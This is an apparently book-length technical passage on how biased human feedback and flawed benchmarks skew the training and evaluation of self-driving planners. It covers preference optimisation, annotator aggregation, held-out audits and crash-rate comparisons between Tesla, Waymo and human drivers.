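Many recent systems skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training adjusts the planner itself. Yang and colleagues give the loss for a preferred path y⁺ and a rejected path y⁻ as

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the planner gives a path in the scene, π_ref is the probability before this training, β controls the strength of the preference update, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the change in a path's log-probability as its reward. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred path and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss from its initial value of 0.69 to 0.22. The method relies on the Bradley–Terry assumptions but has no separate reward weights to inspect for one annotator's influence.

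Yang and colleagues say the central design choice is how to construct the pairs. One method they describe, DriveDPO, combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so it can reject paths that look human but are unsafe. Another, Drive My Way, aligns the planner with one driver's habits.

A vision-language model can also choose the preferred path. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick the best of 12 paths from a planner, which gave 11 pairs per scene. They compared this method with using pairs from WOD-E2E's human ratings. All three planners below also imitated the path that annotators rated highest.

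| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Average distance from the best-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| With human preference pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| With pairs chosen by Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on Gemini's pairs gave the higher score, but the planner's paths were closer to the annotators' favourite when it was trained on human pairs. The researchers suggest that human data can be noisy, but they had only three human pairs per scene, and that small number may explain the result. Gemini's own selections scored 7.30, only slightly above the 7.23 for the planner's most probable paths. In the paper's example of an improvement, the new planner proceeds more efficiently than the cautious earlier versions when a jaywalker has nearly finished crossing.

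Some datasets of human preferences reflect the judgments of very few people. In *DriveCritic*, the main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs alone and discarded those that were too ambiguous. Each pair contained a recorded human path and an alternative. The author preferred the human path in 91.7% of pairs that mostly traded lane keeping against progress, and in 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress. For training, Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in pairs of the first type and used GPT-5 to label pairs of the second. Always choosing the human path would match 78.2% of the test labels. Their trained model, which saw the paths in shuffled order, matched 76%.

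*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used much broader data. Annotators judged whether recorded human driving was reasonable in clips where it scored poorly on standard rules, producing 33,577 two-second examples. A vision-language model learned from these examples which rules to apply in each scene. If the annotators approved the driving but a rule gave it a low score, the training label marked that rule as not applicable.

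This works well when a driver leaves the lane to pass an obstacle. But if annotators habitually excuse drivers who cut corners, the model learns to drop the lane rule on bends, and its scores will no longer reveal corner-cutting. The larger version agreed with the annotators on 81% to 84% of test clips, depending on the cut-off, while the fixed rules agreed on 44% to 67%. Calling every clip reasonable would have scored 76.7%. Annotators produced the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so these figures cannot show whether the annotators had such a habit.

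### What annotators believe about the car

People who compare two drives may also be judging what the car would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that steers perfectly. If annotators choose it because they overestimate how well the car steers, the trained model may take the cliff road and drive off the edge.

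The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Participants then compared pairs of lawful drives. In each pair, one car was quicker and the other left more room for error. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen a video of the crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen a video of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more careful in general,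 whatever they believe about this particular car.

A simulation on a grid with two cliff squares tested whether training improves when the annotator knows how often the agent's moves are random. When the agent always carried out its chosen move, the average return was 7.92 if the simulated annotator knew this and 3.47 if it assumed that half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.36 if the annotator knew this and −8.45 if it assumed that none were. But when 10% of moves were random, the average return was higher if the annotator assumed that none were (3.11) than if it knew the true rate (1.47).

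Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds. For a driving model, that means recording which version the annotators saw, because a preference for early braking may reflect a fault that a later version no longer has. It also means choosing clips carefully, because showing only the car's best drives could make annotators too willing to reward risky ones.

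### Separate labels for safety and preference

The question "which drive is better?" leaves each annotator to decide privately how much safety matters. If one car runs a red light and arrives 20 seconds sooner, an annotator who prefers it may have missed the light, or seen it and not minded. Asking separately which car completed the task better and whether each drive was safe distinguishes these cases.

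*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that trains a planner on both preferences and safety labels. PreSa fits the preferences while requiring the planner's average probability of labelling a drive's safety correctly to stay at or above a set value. The planner meets this constraint by making safe drives more probable, and unsafe drives less probable, than a reference level. A multiplier increases the penalty while the planner violates the constraint, so the developer sets the required level of safety openly instead of leaving it to each annotator.

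The team collected human feedback on two simulated tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. They compared PreSa with a planner trained on a single "general preference" that covered both safety and task completion. People judged the results without knowing which method had produced each drive.

| Task | Safe drives, single general preference | Safe drives, separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 80% | 87% |
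| U-turn | 73% | 83% |
| Average | 77% | 85% |

Annotators also rated PreSa's task completion slightly higher. But the evaluation used only 10 drives per method across three training runs. Even if that means 30 drives per task, a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. PreSa also had a different training objective and more labels per pair, so the test does not isolate the benefit of asking two questions.

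Combining the two answers into one label can make a planner too cautious to be useful. Gong and colleagues generated feedback from known rewards and safety costs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. One baseline, which counted a drive as good only if it was both safe and preferred, learned to drive safely but earned almost no reward. PreSa also stayed within the safety limit on average, and earned 0.27 on a scale where 1 is the best return in the data. A version of an earlier method that learns separate reward and cost models earned more, 0.39, but exceeded the limit by 28%.

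## Testing the trained model against independent evidence

Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training clips. It won't reveal bias in the feedback if the same annotators labelled the test examples under the same guideline, because both sets of labels then contain the same systematic errors.

### Why the usual test set rewards skew

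The annotators described earlier favour a following gap of 1.7 seconds, when the reference standard is 2.0. Their test labels also average 1.7 s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 s. On those labels, a model that follows at 1.7 s has a mean squared error of 0.25 (0.5²), while one that follows at the correct 2.0 s has an error of 0.34 (0.5² + 0.3²). The developer would therefore reject the better model, and a larger test set with the same bias would not change that.

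Testing on one annotator's labels after training on everyone else's would expose that person's habits, but not a bias that the whole group shares.

### Designing a held-out audit

A held-out audit tests the model on data that was kept out of training and that people other than the original annotators judge independently. Like the specialists who check a draft guideline, the auditors should work directly from the reference standard and should not have helped write the guideline or label data under it.

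The auditors also must not know the original labels or which version of the model was driving. Mixing in clips of human drivers helps to hide the version and gives a baseline for comparison. Any written description of a clip should come from someone with no stake in the result. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the crash reports that companies file about their automated vehicles. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the language model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording of the reports. In a separate test, the language model judged whether crashes were serious enough to report to the police. Changing only the company's name changed its answer in 14% of cases, though some of that may be ordinary inconsistency. People may be less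 easily swayed by a company's name, but hiding it takes almost no effort.

As with object labels, the audit needs a random sample and a separate sample weighted toward rare hazards. Suppose auditors find 3 errors in 300 random clips of ordinary driving and 27 in 300 clips of hazardous scenes. The error rates are 1% and 9%, so the combined rate of 5% describes neither group. If hazardous scenes make up 2% of real driving, the overall error rate is about 1.2% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 9%). The error rate in hazardous scenes should have its own pass mark.

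If all 600 clips had instead come from one random sample, 30 errors would give a 95% interval of roughly 3.3% to 6.7%. That interval assumes the clips are independent. Ten clips from the same drive share a road, the weather and often the same mistake, so 600 clips from 60 drives might be only as informative as about 200 from separate drives. It is better to sample many drives and take few clips from each.

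By the same calculation as in the guideline pilot, a model that makes no errors on 300 clips could still have a true error rate of about 1%. The developer can set a pass mark by deciding in advance how many errors to allow. Each of the three plans below has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true error rate is 1%.

| Errors allowed | Clips needed | Chance that a model with a true error rate of 0.5% passes |
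|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The smallest audit takes the least work, but it fails most models whose error rate is half the maximum the standard allows. The developer has to choose a row before seeing any results. A developer who finds one error in 299 clips and then extends the sample to 473 has given the model two chances to pass, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

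The audit clips also lose their independence if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, so each major version needs at least some fresh clips.

### What Waymo's validation tested

Xu and colleagues tested whether the Rater Feedback Score identifies good driving by comparing it with closed-loop results in Waymax, a driving simulator. They made the simulated car follow the rated paths while traffic reacted to it, then scored each run on measures including collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, leaving the route and progress.

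The path with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best path by the closed-loop measures 82% of the time. Distance from the recorded path, the usual open-loop measure, matched them 51% of the time, and guessing among the three rated paths in each scene would match about a third of the time. This is good evidence that the annotators' ratings contain information about safety and progress that distance from the recorded path misses.

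Xu and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. Because the car was fixed to rated paths, the test mostly checked the ratings. It did not test how the score treats a plan that falls between two rated paths or far from all of them. No model drove freely, so the test also did not cover cases where a model's own errors take it off course. None of the measures they name counts running a stop sign or red light, so the ratings of annotators who tolerate rolling stops could still agree with the simulator's results.

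Xu and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Across 19 entries in Waymo's public challenge, the Rater Feedback Score was only mildly related to distance error. One entry, WayNet, had among the smallest distance errors but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most. They take this as confirmation that the new score is needed, but it shows only that the two scores measure different things, not which one is closer to safe driving.

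*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model trained on a score needs to be tested with a different measure. The researchers first trained a vision-language model on recorded driving, then used reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes to raise its Rater Feedback Score. This second stage raised the score on Waymo's official test set from 7.91 to 7.99. In another experiment, they trained on 416 of the rated scenes, and the score also rose on the other 63.

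The gain on unseen scenes is evidence that the model had learned something general about the annotators' ratings, but the gain would appear whether those ratings were right or wrong. If the annotators were too hard on cautious driving, a model trained on their scores would become less cautious and its test score would rise. One of Waymo's examples shows how this could happen. A plan to pass a cyclist lost points because it was much slower than the path rated 10. The slower plan may well have been needlessly hesitant, but the score can't show that the faster one is as safe.

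Recorded driving scored 8.13 on the validation scenes, and Poutine had already reached 8.12 before reinforcement learning. A model that scored 8.5 would match the annotators' preferences better than the recorded driving did. To find out whether it also drove better, a developer could run the model from before and after reinforcement learning in the same closed-loop scenes and measure collisions, traffic violations and progress separately.

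Waymo's dataset can't support that test directly, because its scenes are recordings. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop design because simulating realistic camera images would have taken too many resources. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, addresses this by pairing real recordings with scenes built in the CARLA simulator. A planner can get further by taking more risk in CARLA, but not in the recordings, where the car's progress is fixed. For the CARLA scenes, the benchmark reports route completion and infraction penalties separately. A closed-loop test still needs enough scenes to distinguish planners, and the two tested here performed too similarly in closed loop to rank.

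### When human-likeness penalises safer driving

Some benchmarks score a model on how closely it drives like a human. This is a sensible goal for simulated traffic in a test, and driving predictably helps a real car too. But a human-likeness score uses recorded human driving as its standard, including the drivers' mistakes and any errors in the recording.

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* examines the best-known of these benchmarks, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The challenge runs a model 32 times in each scene and builds a histogram of each feature of its driving, such as speed. It then calculates how probable the recorded driver's values are under those histograms. A model loses points if it stops fully where the recorded driver rolled through at 2 m/s, because the recorded speed is then improbable under the model's histogram.

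Collisions and leaving the road each make up a quarter of the total score. The benchmark records only whether each event happened at any point in a run, and a model scores higher if its result matches the recording. If the recorded car appears to hit something, a model scores better by hitting something too. A single false collision early in a recording can give a model that collides at every step a higher score than one that never collides.

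Such false collisions are common. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes of ordinary driving, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors, such as boxes that overlap although the cars never touched.

Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who followed every recorded path exactly but never collided or left the road. It received 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the current leaderboard. She created this driver by setting the collision and off-road indicators to zero, so the result is a demonstration, not a test of a real model. The comparison with the leaderboard is also rough, because her scenes came from the training data. The driver lost points mainly because it failed to reproduce errors in the data, not because it avoided real crashes. However, the scoring rule would also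 penalize a model for avoiding a crash that a human driver really had.

The benchmark was designed for simulated traffic and was not presented as a test of whether a model is fit for the road. Cornelisse recommends setting limits on collisions and leaving the road, and comparing human-likeness only among models that stay within them. She also suggests measuring how drivers coordinate, for example which gaps they accept and when they yield. A developer looking for skew also needs a limit on traffic violations.

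### Tracing skew to its source

If an audit finds that a model speeds or brakes too hard, the developer needs to know what in the training data caused it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the data from one annotator, recording site or guideline version and see whether the fault shrinks.

Rowe and colleagues ran a test of this form for a different purpose. Part of Poutine's training data came from Japan, where people drive on the left. Without that data, the model's Rater Feedback Score on Waymo's American scenes fell from 8.12 to 7.95, so the Japanese data evidently helped the model match the annotators' ratings. Only direct measurement would show whether it also changed how often the model brakes hard or speeds.

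The table below is hypothetical. Each source supplies about a tenth of the training data. Each figure is an average over several training runs, and the resulting models are all tested in the same closed-loop scenes.

| Training data (hypothetical) | Hard braking per 100 km | Time above the speed limit | Collisions per 1,000 test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.1 | 6.0% | 8 |
| Without a random tenth | 4.2 | 6.1% | 9 |
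| Without annotator A | 4.0 | 5.9% | 8 |
| Without site B | 4.3 | 3.1% | 8 |
| Without guideline version 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.2% | 6 |

Removing any data can change a model, so the developer should compare the removal of each source with a random removal of the same size, the control in the second row. Removing annotator A's data makes no visible difference. Removing site B's data halves the speeding, so the model probably learned much of it from that site's drivers. Removing the labels made under version 1.1 cuts hard braking by more than a third. If that version required the whole car to stop behind the line, annotators may have begun approving abrupt stops that only just met this requirement.

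The collision column is too noisy to interpret. With 8 collisions in 1,000 drives, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 16 per 1,000. The developer would need about 5,800 drives for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 4 per 1,000. Hard braking and speeding are much more frequent, so a difference in them can be detected with fewer drives, but a model that brakes hard less often could still hit more people.

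Testing many sources produces false alarms. Testing 40 annotators on three measures takes 120 comparisons, and about six will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The developer should repeat any striking result with new training runs before blaming anyone.

Sources also overlap. If annotator A labelled most of the clips from site B, removing either source removes much of the other. Removing only A's labels from other sites, and then only other people's labels from site B, can help separate their effects. If feedback from two sites produces the same habit in the model, removing one site changes little, so the developer should also try removing both together. These tests can only locate differences between sources, so they will miss a bias that every source shares.

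Removing clips from the training data may also improve the model because the scenes are gone, rather than because their labels are. To check this, the developer can keep the clips, have independent annotators relabel them, and retrain the model. If the fault shrinks as much as it did when the clips were removed, the labels were responsible. Retraining a large model dozens of times would be very expensive, but if the suspect labels were used only in the final stage of training, the developer needs to repeat only that stage.

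### Comparing crash rates

Crashes on real roads are the evidence least dependent on annotators' opinions. But the results still depend heavily on which crashes evaluators count and which drivers they compare the system with, as Tesla's published figures show.

In 2025, Tesla executives said that cars using FSD were ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla had counted crashes in its own cars only if an airbag deployed, and compared them with federal data on all crashes after which a vehicle was towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both groups, and found that the Teslas travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average car.

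Suppose, for illustration, that average drivers have a tow-away crash every 0.5 million miles and an airbag crash every 1.6 million, while the fleet has an airbag crash every 5 million. The fleet then drives about 3 times as far between airbag crashes as average drivers do. Comparing the fleet's airbag crashes with the drivers' tow-away crashes would give a ratio of 10 for the same driving.

Benedetti warned that even the threefold figure did not mean FSD was three times safer. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. The original figure included Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. A person also supervised the system and could choose when to turn it on. In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation but kept the mismatched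 crash definitions, and then claimed that FSD was seven times safer.

Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at the time or switched off within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Two US senators point out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that dangerous driving by the system can force a person to take over just before a crash, and that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting may raise or lower the US average, but says the improvement is too large for this to matter.

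A later Tesla document, *Article 39*, which supports requests for regulatory exemptions, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, separately for each class of road. This better-matched comparison removes much of the problem of vehicle age and road type. It shows 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. However, it still measures the driver and FSD together, and drivers may turn FSD off when conditions get difficult.

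Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same outcome, and counts only the miles its cars drove without a human driver. Its human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same cities, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars were in 0.29 crashes that set off an airbag per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark's 1.61.

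The injury crash rate was also 82% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark is about 2.56 and the reduction is still about 74%.

Waymo has an interest in the answer, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) approached the reporting problem differently, by reading the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Unless at least two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They counted "maybe" as "yes", which works against the automated vehicles.

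By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' in the same areas (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco.

Both analyses find that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, but their human baselines differ greatly. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which probably explains more, and the study periods differ too. A claim about exactly how much better Waymo's cars do should therefore name the baseline.

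Using the same definition of a serious crash for automated vehicles and human drivers can still mislead if it measures something different for each. In the crash reports that Jang analysed, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage alone would not produce this pattern, because the automated vehicle was usually the one that was hit, often while stationary. Companies tow an automated vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious. Jang therefore accepts a difference only if it holds under every definition tested.

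Empty cars also complicate injury counts. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the study by Teoh and colleagues had nobody inside. Driverless crashes hurt someone less often than human crashes, and Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence that the model drives better.

Crash rates also take too long to measure for each new version of a model. A version with no airbag crashes would still need to drive about 1.9 million miles to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate as high as Waymo's human benchmark. For crashes with serious injuries, which the benchmark puts at 0.21 per million miles, it would need about 14 million miles. Even over that distance, a model that rolls through every empty stop sign might not hit anyone.

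## Correcting judgments that are known to be skewed

Once an audit has traced a skew to particular judgments, the developer has to work out why people made them, because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. For example, giving careless annotators less weight helps if the other annotators are right, but if all the annotators are following a faulty instruction, it favours those who follow it most closely.

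### Choosing a remedy

| Cause | First remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| All the annotators make the same error | Rewrite the guideline or repair the labelling tool | Existing labels stay wrong until someone relabels them |
| One person errs in a consistent direction | Retrain that person, and weight or adjust their labels in the meantime | Errors they share with the group |
| People slip at random | Collect more labels for each clip | Any consistent error |
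| The scene has several defensible answers | Keep the spread of answers | Someone must still decide what the car should do |

Correcting shared errors comes first because most ways of correcting one person's judgments compare them with those of the rest of the group. Relabelling is expensive and can add errors if done carelessly, so it makes sense to reserve it for clips where a wrong label could contribute to a crash or a serious traffic violation.

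A statistical model can help locate the source of labelling errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the errors in a text-labelling task into differences between texts (a standard deviation of 0.74), between annotators (0.30) and between one annotator's separate attempts (0.22). Differences between texts account for about 80% of the total variance, so replacing the weakest annotator would have achieved little. The split does not show whether the difficult texts were ambiguous or misled everyone in the same way, so specialists would have to examine them.

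### The Dawid–Skene method

Suppose annotator A judges clips correctly 90% of the time, while B and C are right 60% of the time. A calls a clip unsafe and the other two call it safe. If safe and unsafe clips are equally common, the odds that this one is unsafe are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 9 × 0.444 = 4

A's answer multiplies the odds that the clip is unsafe by nine, and B's and C's answers each reduce them by a third. The clip is therefore 80% likely to be unsafe, although the majority called it safe.

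The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 4% of clips are unsafe, the starting odds are 1 to 24 instead of even, and the corrected odds are 1 to 6, or about a 14% chance that the clip is unsafe. That is still a good reason for someone to look at the clip again, but a plain "safe" label would hide it.

Developers rarely know their annotators' accuracy in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it for people compiling patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. For driving clips, the method works like this:

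1. Take the share of annotators who gave each answer as a first estimate of the probability that it is right.
2. Estimate how often each annotator says "safe" or "unsafe" when the true answer is "unsafe", and again when it is "safe". Each clip counts in proportion to its current probabilities. These rates form the annotator's confusion matrix. Estimate how common unsafe clips are in the same way.
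3. Use these rates to recalculate the probabilities for every clip, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, step 3 is

pᵢ(k) ∝ π_k ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k)

Here pᵢ(k) is the probability that k is the true answer for clip i, π_k is the share of all clips whose true answer is k, and zᵢₘ is annotator m's answer for clip i. θₘ(j | k) is the rate at which annotator m answers j when the true answer is k.

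The method can work without known answers because accurate annotators agree with other people more often. If A is right on 90% of clips and B and C are each right on 60%, A would agree with B on 58% of clips (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and with C on 58%, while B and C would agree with each other on 52%. If each person is equally accurate on safe and unsafe clips, the only other accuracies that produce these figures are 10%, 40% and 40%, which would mean that all three are usually wrong.

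*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with majority voting in a simulation with three labels per item. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting 85.4%. In another version, where annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% and majority voting 79.4%. Giving each annotator a single reliability weight did no better than majority voting in either case.

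The method needs plenty of labels from each person. With ten manoeuvres, it must estimate 90 error rates for each annotator, and *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes how it can overfit. The paper also suggests using the estimated confusion matrices to choose training for annotators and revise guidelines. If someone often calls unsafe merges safe but makes few other mistakes, an hour of practice on merges may help more than giving all their labels less weight.

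### When annotators share a bias

Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators behave consistently. It also assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Suppose instead that B and C learned from the same faulty examples and always give the same answer, but each is still right 60% of the time and A is still right 90% of the time. A still agrees with each of them on 58% of clips, but B and C now agree with each other on every clip.

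The error rates that best fit this pattern are zero for B and C and 42% for A. The method therefore gives the disputed clip a 100% probability of being safe. A developer who trusted this result would retrain A, the only good annotator.

Starting from the correct error rates does not prevent this. In the first round, the probability that A is right about a disputed clip is 80%. It then falls to 72%, 59% and 36% over the next three rounds because the perfect agreement between B and C raises their estimated accuracy.

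Adding more annotators may not help if their errors are correlated. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that methods that assume independent errors can then keep making a fixed share of mistakes however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. Their method also accounts for which judges tend to vote together, and it outperformed the standard methods on three text datasets with six language models as judges.

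**Known-answer clips** can help correct the estimates. Their correct labels come from a measurement or from specialists working independently of the annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items to set the starting error rates for two language models. When annotators share a strong bias, setting the starting rates is not enough, as the example shows, and it is safer to estimate the rates from the known-answer clips alone and keep them fixed.

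The developer should also check whether different people make mistakes on the same clips. If B and C always err together, they should count as one vote. The odds that the disputed clip is unsafe are then 9 × (0.4/0.6) = 6, or a probability of 86%.

Fifty known-answer clips are too few for precise weights. If A gets 45 of them right, the 95% interval for A's accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. Across that interval, the probability that the disputed clip is unsafe could be anywhere from 62% to 91%, again assuming that B and C are independent and the starting odds are even. The developer also needs enough clips with known hazards to estimate errors on unsafe clips separately.

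If all three annotators ignore a "No Turn on Red" sign, comparing their labels with known answers will reveal the mistake, but no positive weighting of their votes will produce the right label. Someone has to rewrite the guideline and label the clips again.

A reviewer should give a new label rather than simply approve or reject the old one. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated approvals can be equally likely whether a label is correct or reviewers share a bias towards it, in which case further approvals don't help tell the two apart. It also identifies conditions under which a new label can. Its system tracks both possibilities together when deciding whether to accept a label, seek another judgment or send it to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this cut the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%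 compared with tracking the possibilities separately.

### Correcting each person's steering

A confusion matrix suits a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", but steering corrections can also be too large or too late. Beck, Papakipos and Littman (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, made an early attempt to learn from steering feedback. A critic turned a wheel to show how the recorded driver should have steered differently, and a program converted this into a score f between −1 and 1. Training then minimised

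f(θ − θ̂)²

where θ is the recorded steering angle and θ̂ is the model's. A positive score draws the model towards the recorded action, and a negative score pushes it away. With about an hour of simulated driving, the resulting models drove more than 1.5 times as long as behaviour-cloning models before crashing or leaving the road.

Training a model away from a bad action does not always move it towards a good one. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the best angle is 1, the recorded bad angle is −1 and the model predicts −2. Training then pushes the prediction below −2, further from the best angle. Their method also cannot correct for a critic who consistently reacts late.

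*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) introduced MIND MELD, which corrects the feedback before the driving model learns from it. People watch a simulated car and turn a steering wheel the way they think the car should steer. The car does not respond to the wheel, so they have trouble judging how far and when to turn.

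The method begins with calibration, in which everyone corrects the same recorded drives. At each moment, a path-planning program finds the best route to the goal, and a controller calculates the correct steering angle from that route. A neural network learns to predict the person's error, which is the difference between their steering angle and the correct one. Its inputs are the person's corrections just before and after that moment and an embedding, a short list of numbers representing their corrective style. A second part of the network is trained to recover the embedding from the predicted difference, which encourages the embedding to carry useful information about the person.

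A new participant starts with the average embedding of earlier participants. After the calibration drives, training adjusts only this embedding. The network can then correct the participant's feedback on new drives by adding the predicted difference to each steering angle. If someone habitually turns late and too far, the network should learn to undo some of both errors.

In the first human study, with 34 participants, the method improved labels by 63% on a calibration drive kept out of training. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether better labels produced better driving. The study used 76 people to train the network and another 42 to teach a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Each of the 42 used MIND MELD, DAgger and behaviour cloning, in random order.

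MIND MELD improved the new participants' calibration labels by 37.6%. Cars trained with it reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained with behaviour cloning. Its advantage over DAgger was larger for people whose feedback came later (a correlation of 0.36), as one would expect if the method was correcting delay.

This is good evidence that correcting feedback can help a model learn, but weaker evidence for personal embeddings. Neither comparison method corrected the labels, so a single correction applied to everybody might have achieved some of the same gain. The participants were mostly students, and the task had one clear goal and a program that could calculate the right answer. In traffic, such a program's answer would also depend on how its designers ranked safety, law and progress.

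The method assumes that a person's style stays the same, but people may well improve with practice. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) instead used the estimated style to coach people. Another network learned to estimate how someone's demonstrations fell short, without needing correct labels for the new task. In driving-simulator studies, the coaching improved people's demonstrations and led to better learning on new tasks, though the evidence for better learning was modest (p = 0.045). Coaching is probably better than adjusting labels when the same people will keep working on the project.

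### Training on soft labels

When annotators disagree for good reasons, a soft label keeps the disagreement by recording the share of annotators who chose each answer. If 8 of 11 annotators think an object is a pedestrian, the label is 73% "pedestrian" and 27% "something else". Under the usual logarithmic loss, training then moves the model's confidence that this object is a pedestrian towards 73%, whereas a majority label would move it towards 100%.

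Penquitt and colleagues trained two detectors on soft and hard versions of their new labels for the same objects. With soft labels, RT-DETR was better calibrated: its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. On everyday photographs, its average calibration error fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. On Cityscapes, however, one measure of the distance between the detector's probabilities and the annotators' answers rose from 8.3% to 9.5%, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent across datasets. For YOLOv8, calibration improved on only two of the four datasets. The researchers suggest that loss functions designed for hard labels may have limited the gains.

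The share of annotators who expect something can differ from the probability that it will happen. If 73% of annotators think a pedestrian will cross, but such pedestrians cross in only 40% of recordings, a model trained on the annotators' answers will be too confident that pedestrians will cross. The recorded outcomes are a better target for that prediction. Soft labels reproduce a shared bias along with the annotators' disagreement, so they do not correct it.

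### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Some training losses reduce the influence of wrong labels without identifying them. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) defines a noise-tolerant loss as one whose best model is the same whether training uses the clean labels or the noisy ones. Absolute error has this property in simple cases. If annotators miss a share m of half-hidden pedestrians, and the model gives each pedestrian a probability p, the average absolute error is

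(1 − m)(1 − p) + mp

When m is below one half, this is smallest at p = 1, so the model learns to recognise the pedestrians despite the missing labels. When m is above one half, it is smallest at p = 0.

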